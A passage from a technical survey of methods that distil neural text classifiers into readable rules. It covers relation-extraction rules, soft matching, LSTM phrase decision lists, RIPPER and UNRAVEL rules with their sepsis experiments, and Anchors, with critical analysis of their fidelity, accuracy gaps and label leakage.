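The more serious problem is that the test rules can be written only after the network has labelled every test sentence, so they cannot replace it. A "rule" that stored each test sentence with the network's answer would match the network's F1 exactly. The test rules are more general than that, and they may be a useful summary of what the network did on one batch of text. Tang and Surdeanu disclose how they made the rules and compare the set-up to transductive learning, in which a system has access to the unlabelled test data. But someone who wants to replace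 the network needs rules that work on sentences it has never processed, so the relevant row for them is manual + training.

### A likely mix-up in the TACRED figures

The TACRED score for manual + training is probably wrong. The manual rules found 24.24% of the true relations in the test set, and the training rules found 30.26%. Even with no overlap, the two together could find at most 54.50%, but the table lists a recall of 62.95% for the combination.

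The figures for training + test have the opposite problem. The test rules alone found 55.04% of the true relations, and adding the training rules supposedly reduced this to 40.90%. Adding rules could lower recall if a wrong rule overrode a right one, but it should not reduce the number of sentences that match at least one rule. Yet the number of relations output for every 100 true ones, calculated by dividing recall by precision, also falls, from 92 to 73.

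If the two rows are swapped, both contradictions disappear. Manual + training would then have a recall of 40.90% and an F1 of 47.40, while training + test would have a recall of 62.95% and an F1 of 58.20. The order would also match CoNLL04, where manual + training scores lower than training + test. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and confirming it would require the original outputs. If it is right, the gap on TACRED between the network and the rules that could replace it is about 23 F1 points, nearly twice the published 12.

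### Where the points are lost

Rules can lose accuracy because their format cannot express what the network does, or because they fit the sentences they came from but fail on new ones. The accuracy gap between the network and the manual + test rules roughly measures the first loss, because the test rules were built using the network's answers on the same sentences. The change in accuracy when training rules replace the test rules roughly measures the second.

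| | TACRED | CoNLL04 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to the rule format | 2.2 | 15.7 |
| Lost on new sentences | 10.1 as published, 20.9 if the rows are swapped | 13.0 |

On TACRED, most of the loss comes from new sentences, because the rules require exact matches. A rule with the trigger "daughter", for example, does not match a sentence about a son. On CoNLL04, the rule format accounts for slightly more of the loss than new sentences do. One reason may be missing triggers, since the generator cannot build a rule without one. In the sample that Tang and Surdeanu checked by hand, the explanation classifier marked no words outside the two names in 19.41% of CoNLL04 cases, compared with 4.12% on TACRED.

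These are only estimates. Both combinations include the manual rules, which can hide some of the format's losses because they are right more often than the network when they match (86% precision on TACRED, against 72%). Manual + test also had higher recall on TACRED than the network (71.64% against 69.11%), so it was not simply a copy. The training rules differ from the test rules in their labels as well as their source sentences. They use the correct labels instead of the network's, which should make them better at the task but worse as a description of the network. Their score without the manual rules is also artificially low, because the generator skipped every training sentence that a manual rule already covered.

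Tang and Surdeanu (2023) point to another weakness of the format in a follow-up study, *Bootstrapping Neural Relation and Explanation Classifiers*. Their generator produces only syntactic patterns, although a simple word pattern is sometimes better. For example, a job title directly before a person's name, as in "Senator Lopez", usually gives that person's title, so no trigger word is needed.

The same study offers some evidence that generated rules can work on new sentences. Tang and Surdeanu hid all the labels in TACRED's training set and labelled what they could with the seed rules. They then repeatedly trained the network, generated rules from it and used those rules to label more sentences. This time they tested each rule on a small labelled sample and discarded it if its precision was below 50%. After the first round, the rules had correctly labelled 7.64% of the training relations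 outside the seed examples, while a network trained on the same seeds had correctly labelled 3.70%. A network trained on the rules' labels eventually reached an F1 of 53.97, compared with 48.56 for one trained on its own labels. Tang and Surdeanu suggest that simple patterns are less likely to overfit to the quirks of a small training set. However, the networks in this study had few labels to learn from, so the result does not show that rules would do as well against a fully trained network.

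All of these scores compare the rules with the correct labels. The original study does not report fidelity, but its recall figures put a rough limit on it. On CoNLL04, the network found 76.30% of the true relations and manual + training found 39.57%. The network was therefore right and the rules wrong on at least about 37% of the true relations, so fidelity on true relations was at most about 63%. On TACRED, the same calculation gives a limit of about 72% if the rows are swapped, or 94% with the published figures. No similar limit can be calculated for sentences with no relation.

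### Do the marked words contain the whole reason?

Tang and Surdeanu did not test whether their explanations are faithful. They argue that the explanations are faithful by design because the relation classifier relies only on the marked words. The classifier does receive only the vectors of the marked words and the two names, but SpanBERT processes the entire sentence before the explanation classifier marks anything. The vector for "of" can therefore carry information about every other word, including an unmarked "not". The no-relation classifier uses the summary of the whole sentence, regardless of the marks.

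This is a known problem with language models of this kind. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) points out that importance scores over such vectors reflect unknown interactions between all the words, not the importance of individual ones. It therefore separates the two stages, so that the predictor receives only the words that the extractor selected. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) calls this stricter arrangement "faithful by design".

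Tang and Surdeanu adapted Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's rationale method for comparison. They replaced its two separate networks with a single shared SpanBERT and found that this worked better. Leaked information would produce this kind of improvement, though sharing may also help for other reasons.

One of their own examples suggests that information does leak. A sentence states that Benjamin Chertoff was "not a close relative" of Michael Chertoff. The network wrongly output "other family", with no word marked outside the two names. It could not have used the shared surname, since placeholders had replaced both names. It might have relied on both being people, but it seems more likely that the word "relative" influenced the output through the vectors for the names.

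F1 alone cannot show which model gives better explanations. The adapted version of Lei and colleagues' method had an F1 of 69.14 on TACRED and 79.11 on CoNLL04, almost the same as Tang and Surdeanu's network, but it marked very different words. On TACRED sentences where a hand-written rule applied, only 4.65% of the words it marked were in the rule, compared with 95.63% for Tang and Surdeanu's network, so it evidently marked far too many words.

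Tang and Surdeanu themselves marked the words that they thought explained the relation in 100 TACRED sentences, without seeing any method's output. Measured against their annotations, the network's marks had an F1 of 62.05, compared with 36.48 for the best competing method, 18.09 for LIME and 16.79 for SHAP. This is good evidence that the explanations are plausible, meaning that they look right to people, but not that they are faithful, because a network could mark sensible words and still base its answer on others.

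It would be more direct to blank out the unmarked words in the text itself, as in the "refund" test. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, did something close to this with whole paragraphs, though the paper acknowledges that its vectors probably leak some information. The probabilities the model gave to its labels fell slightly when it was run on only the selected paragraphs, and by 20% when it was run on everything except those paragraphs.

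Leakage matters for the rules because a rule keeps the marked word but loses its vector. In one TACRED sentence, the network marked only "of" and "the" and got the relation right. The vectors for those words may have contained plenty of information about the sentence, but a rule triggered by "of the" contains almost none beyond the types and the paths. This may partly explain why the training rules had a precision of only 49.39% on TACRED. Grammatical words are not always bad triggers, though. In the follow-up study, a rule for job titles was triggered by a comma followed by "a", as in "Sean Parker, a 17-year-old student". It matched 120 training sentences and was right for 102 of them.

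### Soft matching

Tang and Surdeanu thought exact matching was a main cause of the lost recall and suggested trying soft matching. A soft matcher scores how similar a sentence is in meaning to a rule, and applies the rule if the score is high enough. A rule for "founded" might then match a sentence with "created".

In *NERO*, the work they cited, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2019) asked people to assign relations to frequent phrases, such as a person "founded" an organisation. They used these labelled phrases as rules, and first labelled the sentences that matched a rule exactly. A small network then scored how similar each remaining sentence was to each rule, from −1 to 1, and used the scores to assign provisional labels. They trained a relation classifier on both sets of sentences. With 270 rules, it did about as well as models trained on 3,000 labelled sentences. This approach saves labelling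 effort, but it produces another neural network that users cannot read.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Vacareanu, Alam and colleagues (2024) kept using the rules at prediction time. They built their syntactic rules much as Tang and Surdeanu did, from the shortest dependency path between the two names. To train the matcher without human-labelled relations, they picked random sentences from a large collection of text, chose two names in each, and generated a rule from the path between them. They also asked ChatGPT to paraphrase many of the sentences, which brought the total to about 5.6 million pairs of rules and sentences. The matcher learned to give similar vectors to a rule and its own sentence (or a paraphrase of it), and dissimilar vectors to mismatched pairs.

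They then tested three versions. "Hard" accepts only exact matches, "soft" accepts any pair whose similarity is above a threshold, and "hybrid" uses soft matching only when exact matching fails. The system wrote rules for each relation from only one or five example sentences. The table shows F1 scores for the three versions and for MNAV, a neural classifier that, unlike the rule system, had labelled training data, though for other relations. The MNAV figures for TACRED come from its original publication.

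| Test | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | MNAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED, one example | 5.56 | 24.78 | 24.52 | 12.39 |
| TACRED, five examples | 17.50 | 34.59 | 34.48 | 30.04 |
| NYT29 (news), one example | 3.01 | 15.44 | 16.76 | 29.00 |
| NYT29 (news), five examples | 6.52 | 19.84 | 22.76 | 21.12 |

Soft matching raised F1 in every case, mainly by raising recall. On TACRED with one example, recall rose from 2.94% to 19.69%, while precision fell from 51.35% to 33.46%. Soft matching therefore narrowed the gap, and the hybrid version beat MNAV in three of the four tests.

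These results don't show how much of the 12 to 29 points the matcher would recover for Tang and Surdeanu's rules. The scores are not comparable, because few-shot tests are much harder than the full TACRED task, where a network can learn from thousands of labelled sentences. The matcher also makes decisions harder to understand, because it is itself a language model with about 350 million parameters. When it decides that "Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft" matches a rule about "founded", a person can read the rule but not the reason for the match. Adding a second network to interpret the rules defeats some of the purpose of summarising the first one in readable form.

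### Is being able to edit the rules worth the loss?

Tang and Surdeanu accept that the rules are less accurate than the network and argue that the loss may be worth it for a system an organisation must maintain for years. Like Craven, they point out that an expert can correct one rule without affecting the others. Correcting a neural network usually means retraining it, which may change its answers on sentences it used to get right. They relied on earlier work for this argument and did not test it themselves.

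Vacareanu and colleagues tested this on a small scale. Two experts each had up to two hours to improve the rules for one TACRED relation, an organisation's parent company. Many of the automatic rules were far too specific, such as one that required a chain of links through "taken", "operating" and "brandname". The experts could add general rules, such as one for an organisation described as a subsidiary of another. F1 for this relation rose from 15.57 to 19.42 with one expert's rules and to 19.77 with the second expert's, without reducing performance on the other relations. When the researchers also raised the matching threshold for this relation, the scores reached 31.78 and 34.03. They list the same 15.57 for the unedited rules under both thresholds, so it is unclear how much raising the threshold alone would have improved F1.

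Two hours of expert work gained 4 points on one relation, a real but modest improvement on a relation the system had been handling badly. Closing a gap of 20 points or more across all of TACRED's relations by hand would take much longer, if it is possible at all. The argument is stronger for an organisation that has already decided to use rules, perhaps because it must be able to trace every output. It would compare the generated rules with its manual ones, since it cannot use the network. Adding the training rules, which nobody had to write, to the manual rules produced large improvements. F1 rose from 28.24 to 50.84 on CoNLL04, and on TACRED it rose from 37.81 to 58.20 as published, or to 47.40 if the rows are swapped.

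More recent work suggests that a rule generator should test its rules before keeping them, which Tang and Surdeanu's first version did not do. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) used a language model to write text patterns that find personal information in court decisions, such as names, dates and case numbers. After training, the patterns run without the language model. When the model revised its patterns based on their mistakes, without checking them on other data, F1 for information with a fixed format, such as dates, fell from 74.2 to 63.2. When the system accepted only revisions that passed a check on held-out text, F1 rose to 83.5. Patterns can find names and dates more easily than relations, but they still did worse than a neural model trained on the task. On the official test set, 22 rules had a precision of 73.8% and a recall of 71.9%, against 83.6% and 91.9% for the neural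 model.

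## Newsgroups and clinical notes: rules learned from gradient-weighted words

Rules for labelling a whole document can be simpler than rules for finding relations, because the label doesn't depend on which name is the subject. A rule can test for words and phrases without a parser. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, extracted rules that each tested for a single phrase, such as "if the review contains 'never go back there', output 'negative'". Replacing the network with these rules lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points. Later rules combined several words and sometimes matched the network's outputs almost perfectly. However, they test importance scores that only the network can compute, and those scores may reveal the output that the rules are supposed to predict.

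### Scoring phrases inside an LSTM

An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a list of numbers called the cell state. At each word, a forget gate multiplies each number in the cell state by a factor between 0 and 1, and the network then adds new content. After the last word, $T$, the network computes $h_T=o_T\odot\tanh(c_T)$, where $o_T$ is another gate, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and $c_T$ is the final cell state. The score of class $i$ is $W_ih_T$, where $W_i$ is a list of learned weights.

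Murdoch and Szlam split this score into one factor per word. The cell state starts at zero, so the final state is the sum of all the changes along the way:

$$\exp(W_ih_T)=\prod_{j=1}^{T}\beta_{i,j},\qquad \beta_{i,j}=\exp\bigl(W_i\,(o_T\odot(\tanh c_j-\tanh c_{j-1}))\bigr)$$

If $\beta_{i,j}$ is above 1, reading word $j$ raised the score of class $i$. These factors do not account for later forget gates, which may erase what a word contributed, and they marked many irrelevant words as important. The additive cell decomposition refines them by multiplying each word's contribution by all the forget gates that come after it.

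Murdoch and Szlam considered only phrases of up to five consecutive words with factors above 1.1. To score a phrase, they multiplied the factors of its words, averaged the product over every occurrence of the phrase, and divided the average for one class by the average for the other. The phrases, sorted by score, form a decision list. Running the list takes only string matching, so the network is no longer needed.

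They tried this on Yelp reviews, film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and WikiMovies. In WikiMovies, the network answers questions about films by finding a name or other term in Wikipedia articles, and the rules are templates, such as "written by" followed by a name. For comparison, they built rules from gradients.

| Data set | LSTM accuracy | Rules from cell decomposition | Gap (points) | Rules from gradients | Gap (points) |
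|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.3% | 86.5% | 8.8 | 65.0% | 30.3 |
| SST | 87.3% | 76.2% | 11.1 | 68.0% | 19.3 |
| WikiMovies | 80.1% | 74.3% | 5.8 | 57.4% | 22.7 |

The quality of the word scores clearly matters, since accuracy shifted by 8 to 21 points when only the scores changed and the kind of rule stayed the same. The refinement for forget gates helped less consistently, as the unrefined factors did slightly better on SST (77.4%).

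Murdoch and Szlam reported accuracy but not fidelity, though their figures put bounds on fidelity for the two-class tasks. On Yelp, the network was wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the rules on 13.5%, so fidelity was between 81.8% and 91.2%, depending on how far those errors overlap. The same calculation for SST gives 63.5% to 88.9%.

The errors they printed show that a rule based on a single phrase can miss context. "Gets the job done" is a sensible sign of a positive review, but the rule also matched "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental", which is negative. The network classified that sentence correctly. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) went on to score combinations of words inside an LSTM, including negations, in *Beyond Word Importance*, but their method explains single predictions and does not produce rules.

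### Newsgroup rules with several conditions

In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) built rules that can combine words. The neural network they explained sorted posts from four online discussion groups, on space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. It ignored word order and took as input 30,346 numbers, one per word, each larger if the word was frequent in the post and rare elsewhere. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was 0.82 against the correct labels.

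The rules came from a four-step process:

1. Run the network on a post and note the predicted class. Compute the gradient of that class's output with respect to each word's number, and multiply the gradient by the number.
2. Keep only the sign of the result. A word gets +1 if it raises the output of the predicted class and −1 if it lowers it. A score of 0 means, in practice, that the word is absent.
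3. Keep the 1,000 words whose signs are most informative about the correct labels.
4. Give the signs and the network's predicted classes to a rule learner called RIPPER.

RIPPER, which dates from 1995, splits the documents into a growing set and a pruning set. It starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that best separates the target class from the rest of the growing set. It then deletes conditions from the end of the rule while this reduces errors on the pruning set. Next it removes the documents the rule covers and starts another rule. It stops when a new rule is wrong on more than half of the pruning documents it matches. Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER separately for each class, so the electronics rules, for example, only separate "electronics" from "others".

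They measured fidelity as F1 against the network's outputs.

| Class | Number of rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 20 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Medicine | 19 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Electronics | 15 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Cryptography | 11 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

When a post matched a rule, the rule usually predicted the class the network had assigned, but many posts matched no rule for their assigned class. The network classified 411 posts as electronics, and the electronics rules missed 147 of them. Across all four classes, the rules missed 507 of 1,579 posts.

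Most space rules test for one word, such as "orbit" or "shuttle". Electronics posts share more vocabulary with the other groups, and one of the electronics rules relies mainly on absences:

```
if    "used" has the sign +1
and   "people", "key", "don", "use", "edu", "medication",
      "concept" and "did" are all absent
then  electronics
```

("Don" is what remains of "don't" after splitting.) The rule correctly classified 36 of the 43 posts it covered. Sushil and colleagues read it as a process of elimination, in which the absence of "medication" rules out medicine and the absence of "key" rules out cryptography. This makes sense for those two words, but it is harder to see what the absence of "edu" or "did" rules out. RIPPER may have added those words only because they happened to separate a few posts.

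Other rules are useful in the same way as the discovery of "Posting" in the atheism classifier. "Photography" with the sign +1 gave medicine in all 13 cases. "Com" and "metzger" together gave cryptography in all 9. These two words look like parts of an email address, and someone checking the network would want to know that it might be identifying a regular contributor.

The study reports no accuracy gap because its four yes-or-no rule lists are not combined into a single classifier. Combining them requires a default class. The best choice would be cryptography, the most common class among the posts that the rules missed. With that default, the combined rules could agree with the network on at most 1,242 of the 1,579 posts (79%), based on the printed counts.

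### The best of many runs

The 0.80 is also a favourable figure, because it comes from keeping the highest-scoring rule set for each class. RIPPER shuffles the documents at random, and Sushil and colleagues found that its results depended heavily on the shuffle and on the minimum number of documents each rule had to cover. They tried 50 shuffles, with minimums from 2 up to the size of the class. The standard deviation of the fidelity scores was about 10 points for space, 14 for cryptography, 17 for electronics and 18 for medicine.

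Part of this spread must come from extreme settings that require a rule to cover nearly a whole class, since such rules rarely exist. But the maximum of so many noisy scores is well above the typical score. RIPPER also learned the rules from the same test posts that Sushil and colleagues used to score them. The counts beside the electronics rules, including the default, add up to 1,579, the size of the whole test set. So 0.80 measures how well the best rules fit the posts they came from, and the score would probably be lower on new posts.

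Sushil and colleagues defended choosing the best rule set because, when a set fits badly, a strange rule might come from RIPPER or from the network, and nobody can tell which. They also said they weren't trying to transfer the rules elsewhere. This is fair if the aim is to describe what a network did with one batch of posts, as with the test rules for relation extraction. But it doesn't make the score a good estimate of how well the rules describe the network in general.

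Among rule sets that scored within 1% of the best, 50% to 79% of the rules, depending on the class, also appeared in the chosen set. The sets gave the same output on 94% to 97% of posts. Different rule sets can therefore describe the same behaviour about equally well.

### From words to phrases with gaps

The 2018 method doesn't work for an LSTM, which receives an embedding for each word instead of a single number. *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers* (Sushil, Suster and Daelemans, 2021) extends the approach to such networks with a pipeline called UNRAVEL. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2020 as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*.

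UNRAVEL scores each word by gradient times input. It scores skipgrams of one to four words, with at most two words skipped, by averaging the scores of the words they contain. It keeps the 50 most important skipgrams in each document, and from those the 5,000 with the highest total importance in the training data. It then converts each skipgram's score in a document to one of five levels, from −− (strongly lowers the output of the predicted class) to ++ (strongly raises it), where 0 means the skipgram is absent.

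PART, a rule learner from 1998, turns these levels into a decision list. It grows part of a decision tree, converts one path into a rule, discards the rest of the tree, removes the documents the rule covers, and starts again. The order of the rules matters here, because Sushil and colleagues explain one rule by saying that it applies only after an earlier rule has removed the documents that earlier rule covers. However, they also write that readers can understand PART's rules independently of their order.

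The evaluation is a clear improvement on the 2018 one. Sushil and colleagues trained PART only on the training documents, tuned its settings on a separate validation set, and measured fidelity on test documents used for neither.

### Sepsis documents with a known labelling rule

To check whether the rules were sensible, Sushil and colleagues built a task with a known answer. The task was about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and used sentences from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records.

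The clinical dataset includes 50,000 constructed documents of 17 sentences each. One sentence mentions an infection, such as meningitis or endocarditis. Six mention signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, an abnormal white-cell count, altered mental status, tachycardia (a fast heartbeat), tachypnea (fast breathing) and hyperglycemia (high blood sugar). The other ten are unrelated. A language-processing tool detected which of these terms were negated, as in "no signs of infection". A document counts as septic if its infection term and at least two of its inflammation terms are not negated. Another 20,000 documents contain only unrelated sentences and are non-septic. Overall, 49% of documents are septic.

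The labelling rule is known, so the medical terms and the words that negate them can be listed as the gold words that should matter. *Synthetic dataset to explain and evaluate rules learned by RNNs* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2019) illustrates how word scores are tested against this list with the text "No evidence of infection was found. Altered mental status exists." Seven of its words are on the gold list: "no", "evidence", "of", "infection", "altered", "mental" and "status". If five of the seven highest-scoring words are among them, the word scores are 71.4% accurate.

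The actual results were much lower. Multiplying the gradients by the embeddings recovered between 26.0% and 50.2% of the gold words, depending on the network. Adding up squared gradients recovered 17.8% to 38.2%, and adding up raw gradients 13.7% to 33.5%. Multiplying by the embeddings did best for all four networks, which is good evidence that it is the best of the three methods but weaker evidence that the scores are right.

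The most accurate network (96.5%) had the lowest recovery (26.0%), while the least accurate (92.0%) had the highest (50.2%). Sushil and colleagues suggest that the larger network had learned to use words outside the gold list. The list also omits punctuation, which helps to show where a negation ends, and includes words that a classifier could safely ignore, such as "signs" in "no signs of infection". Knowing the labelling rule does not fully reveal what a network learned, especially one that gets 8% of the labels wrong.

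### Fidelity on real notes and film reviews

Sushil and colleagues also explained two classifiers that detected sepsis in real MIMIC-III notes and one that labelled SST film reviews as positive or negative. For a comparison without gradients, they gave PART only the presence or absence of the most frequent skipgrams. For the film reviews, they compared UNRAVEL with rules from Anchors, which condition directly on words. The table shows fidelity as macro F1 (%) against the network's outputs, with the number of rules in brackets. The two numbers after "synthetic" are the LSTM's hidden units and embedding dimensions.

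| Source model | Network's score | UNRAVEL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 and 100 | 96.5% accuracy | 98.90 (32) | 75.65 (63) |
| Synthetic, 100 and 50 | 95.5% accuracy | 99.46 (13) | 77.67 (60) |
| Synthetic, 50 and 100 | 92.0% accuracy | 99.97 (2) | 83.19 (26) |
| Synthetic, 50 and 50 | 92.4% accuracy | 98.24 (49) | 84.30 (46) |
| Notes including discharge notes | 0.68 macro F1 | 97.9 (16) | 61.7 (825) |
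| Notes without discharge notes | 0.60 macro F1 | 77.3 (196) | did not finish |
| Film reviews | 84.1% accuracy | 80.2 (87) | Anchors: 70.3 (10) |

On the synthetic data, UNRAVEL's rules had 14 to 23 points higher fidelity than the gradient-free rules. On the clinical notes, with discharge notes included, their fidelity was 36 points higher, with about a fiftieth as many rules. When discharge notes were excluded, the gradient-free method had not finished running after several weeks.

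The networks performed poorly on real clinical notes. Only about a tenth of patients had sepsis, and the networks' F1 on those patients was 0.41 with discharge notes and 0.27 without. The study does not report how accurate the rules were on these notes, but rules that closely copy such a network would be unsuitable for diagnosis.

The rules may still help someone debug the network. One rule for the discharge notes outputs "septic" if the skipgram "sepsis major surgical" has the level ++, and it matched the network's output for all 209 training notes it covered. In those notes, 70% of septic cases mention sepsis outright, so the network had apparently learned to detect mentions of the diagnosis instead of its signs. Sushil and colleagues suggest removing such mentions and retraining. Skipgrams also make some rules easier to read. On the synthetic data, rules over single words had nearly the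 same fidelity, but one tested only for "no", without indicating what was negated.

The 10-point difference between UNRAVEL and Anchors is less informative than it seems. UNRAVEL had 87 rules while Anchors had 10, and UNRAVEL's rules also used the network's gradients on every review they classified.

### The network must run before the rules can

To check whether "circuit" has the sign +1 in a new post, someone has to run the network and compute the gradient for the class it predicts. They therefore know the network's prediction before they can check the condition. The same is true of UNRAVEL's five levels. Only the conditions that require a word to be absent can be checked from the text alone.

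These rules therefore cannot replace the network, so the accuracy gap on the film reviews does not measure the loss from replacing it. UNRAVEL's rules were 71% accurate there, about 13 points below the LSTM. Sushil and colleagues note that this loss is smaller than the one Murdoch and Szlam reported for their gradient rules, but gradients were the weakest of the scores that Murdoch and Szlam tried. On the same task, the phrases from their cell decomposition lost 11.1 points and the unrefined factors lost 9.9. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but these older rules lost less than UNRAVEL's and run on text alone.

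One could drop the scores and keep the words, so that "circuit = +1" becomes "'circuit' is present". Neither study measured how this would affect accuracy. A condition like "just = −1", which appears in the electronics rule with the joint-highest precision (24 out of 24), also has no sensible equivalent without its score.

### Do the scores give away the answer?

Computing the scores requires the network, which would be harmless if the aim were only to understand the network. A more serious problem is that the scores depend on the predicted class, which is what the rules have to predict.

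With two classes, the probabilities of "septic" and "non-septic" add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose that "hyperglycemia" always pushes the network towards "septic", however slightly. If the network predicts "septic", the word's score for the predicted class is positive. If it predicts "non-septic", the score is negative. A list with two rules can then copy the network on every document that contains the word:

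1. If "hyperglycemia" is + or ++, output septic.
2. Otherwise, output non-septic.

Because the sign encodes the answer, the list would have perfect fidelity on those documents even if the network had barely used the word to make its decision.

The synthetic data is unusually vulnerable to this. All 50,000 documents with medical terms contain a sentence that mentions hyperglycemia, and the other 20,000 contain none of the terms and are non-septic. For one of the networks, UNRAVEL produced two rules with 99.97% fidelity. The paper does not include them, so they may not look like the list above. But two rules based on the presence of words could not express "at least two of six signs", and such a short list probably could not capture almost every decision of an LSTM without help from the scores, though the network might have learned something much simpler than the labelling rule.

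One of the printed rules raises the same suspicion. It outputs "septic" if "hyperglycemia", "infection" and "altered" are all ++ and eight phrases, such as "no infection", are absent. It matched the network's output for all 17,466 training documents it covered. Sushil and colleagues point out that it resembles the labelling rule, with one infection and two signs of inflammation. But every document with medical terms mentions hyperglycemia and altered mental status, so the presence of those words cannot separate septic documents from the rest of that group. The ++ levels must be what separates them. Some of this is legitimate, because a word's score can also change when the word is negated, and a useful explanation should reflect that. The published figures don't separate the effect of negation from the suspected one.

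The leak also makes the rules easy to misread. A rule in the 2019 slides outputs "non-septic" when "infection" is negative, and it was right in 2,899 of 2,985 cases. If the scores are for the predicted class, as in the later paper, "infection" pushed the network away from "non-septic" but was outweighed. A reader might think it pushed the network towards "non-septic".

The 2018 study contains a small, unintended test with four classes. Sushil and colleagues learned rules for the correct labels of the training posts, once from the original word features and once from signs. This time they computed the gradients for the correct class, so the signs depended directly on the labels that the rules had to predict. Macro F1 was 2% higher with the signs, which they attributed to the network's ability to generalise. Another explanation is that the signs leaked the labels. The top electronics rule in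 both lists tests for "circuit". With the original features it covered 55 posts, of which 53 were about electronics. With signs it covered 53, all about electronics. The other two posts would drop out if "circuit" counted against their correct classes. The comparison isn't exact, because the counts in the two lists add up to 2,135 and 2,114 posts. A gain of 2% is also small, so the leak may not have helped much with four classes.

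This leak cannot explain all of UNRAVEL's results either. If the scores always gave away the answer, fidelity on the film reviews would be far above 80.2%. A score's sign is informative only if the word is present and usually pushes the network in the same direction. Film-review sentences are short and share few phrases, and an LSTM may treat "funny" quite differently after "not". The leak is therefore probably largest on the synthetic documents, which nearly all repeat the same few terms and on which UNRAVEL also gets its best results.

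Two experiments would settle most of this. The first would compute every score for a fixed class, such as "septic", regardless of the network's prediction. The signs could still reflect negation but would no longer flip just because the prediction did. The second would keep UNRAVEL's 5,000 important skipgrams but record only whether each is present. The gradient-free comparison is similar but uses the most frequent skipgrams, so its lower fidelity could come from a worse choice of phrases, the loss of context or the absence of the leak. Rules from the second experiment would also run without the network, so a real accuracy gap could be measured.

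## Ranking words and local rules over a whole corpus

Rules that test only which words a text contains can run without the network, and their conditions cannot reveal its answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2018 method, Anchors, finds such rules, called anchors, for one prediction at a time, using only the model's outputs. To describe a whole model, one can pick a few anchors that together cover many texts, or rank every word in a corpus by how much it mattered across all the explanations. Either approach gives a short, readable summary but not a complete set of rules. An anchor that is reliable for the text it came from can be wrong about other texts.

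### How Anchors finds a rule

An anchor is a set of words from one text that almost always keeps the model's output the same, even when the other words change. For a sentence containing "not bad", the anchor might be those two words. If a program replaces the other words with similar ones, the output will almost always stay positive.

Let $x$ be the text, $f$ the model, and $D$ the distribution of randomly altered copies of $x$. Restricting $D$ to the copies that keep every word in the anchor $A$ gives $D(\cdot\mid A)$. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues define

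$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[f(z)=f(x)]\bigr],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

where $A(z)$ is 1 if the copy $z$ contains all the anchor's words and 0 if not. Precision must be at least 0.95 in their experiments, and among the rules that qualify, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage. Both formulas refer to altered copies of a single text, so they differ from fidelity and coverage on real texts.

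The number of possible anchors grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the method builds them up one word at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every copy.
2. Make one candidate rule for each word by adding that word.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on altered copies. To save runs, a sampling scheme called KL-LUCB concentrates on the candidate that looks best and the rival that might still beat it, until the difference is clear.
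4. Keep the ten best candidates, add another word to each, and repeat.
5. Among the candidates whose precision is above 0.95 with high confidence, return the one with the highest coverage.

Adding a word can only reduce coverage, so the search drops any candidate that already covers less than the best anchor found so far.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that the public code works somewhat differently. By default, it replaces each word outside the anchor with the placeholder "UNK" half the time, and it looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage. For one restaurant review, it returned the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97. About 12% of the reviews in the data set contained all four words.

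Lopardo and colleagues also found that repeating a word can remove it from the anchor. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. But if "very" appears five times, only 1 in 32 copies lose all five, so "good" alone has a precision of about 97% and passes the threshold. (With four, 1 in 16 copies lose them all, and "good" alone fails.) The resulting rule, "if 'good' is present, output positive", is precise for copies of that review but wrong for every review that contains "good" without "very".

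Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well anchors work on new inputs, using three tabular data sets that covered people's incomes, re-arrests of released prisoners, and loans. Anchors for a neural network correctly predicted its output on 93.4% to 96.7% of the test cases they covered, but an average anchor covered only 1.1% to 16.6% of cases. Ribeiro and colleagues did not repeat the test on text.

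They also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do, or to answer "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions in 43.1% of cases, and all of those predictions were right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions in 89.2% of cases, and 68.3% of those were right. With two explanations, accuracy on the income data was similar for both methods (87.4% with anchors, 89.9% with LIME), but on the re-arrest data it was much higher with anchors (95.8% against 72.9%).

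### Picking a few anchors by hand

One anchor covers few examples, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose a set of anchors that together cover as many validation examples as possible. Finding the best set is too slow, so they build one by adding one anchor at a time, always choosing the anchor that covers the most examples not yet covered. They call this a submodular pick. "Submodular" means that returns diminish, so an anchor never adds more coverage to a set than it would add to a smaller part of that set.

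Here is an invented case with ten reviews and room for three anchors.

| Anchor | Output | Reviews covered |
|---|---|---|
| great | positive | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| friendly | positive | 1, 2, 5 |
| delicious | positive | 3, 4, 6 |
| rude | negative | 7, 8, 9 |
| cold, soup | negative | 9, 10 |

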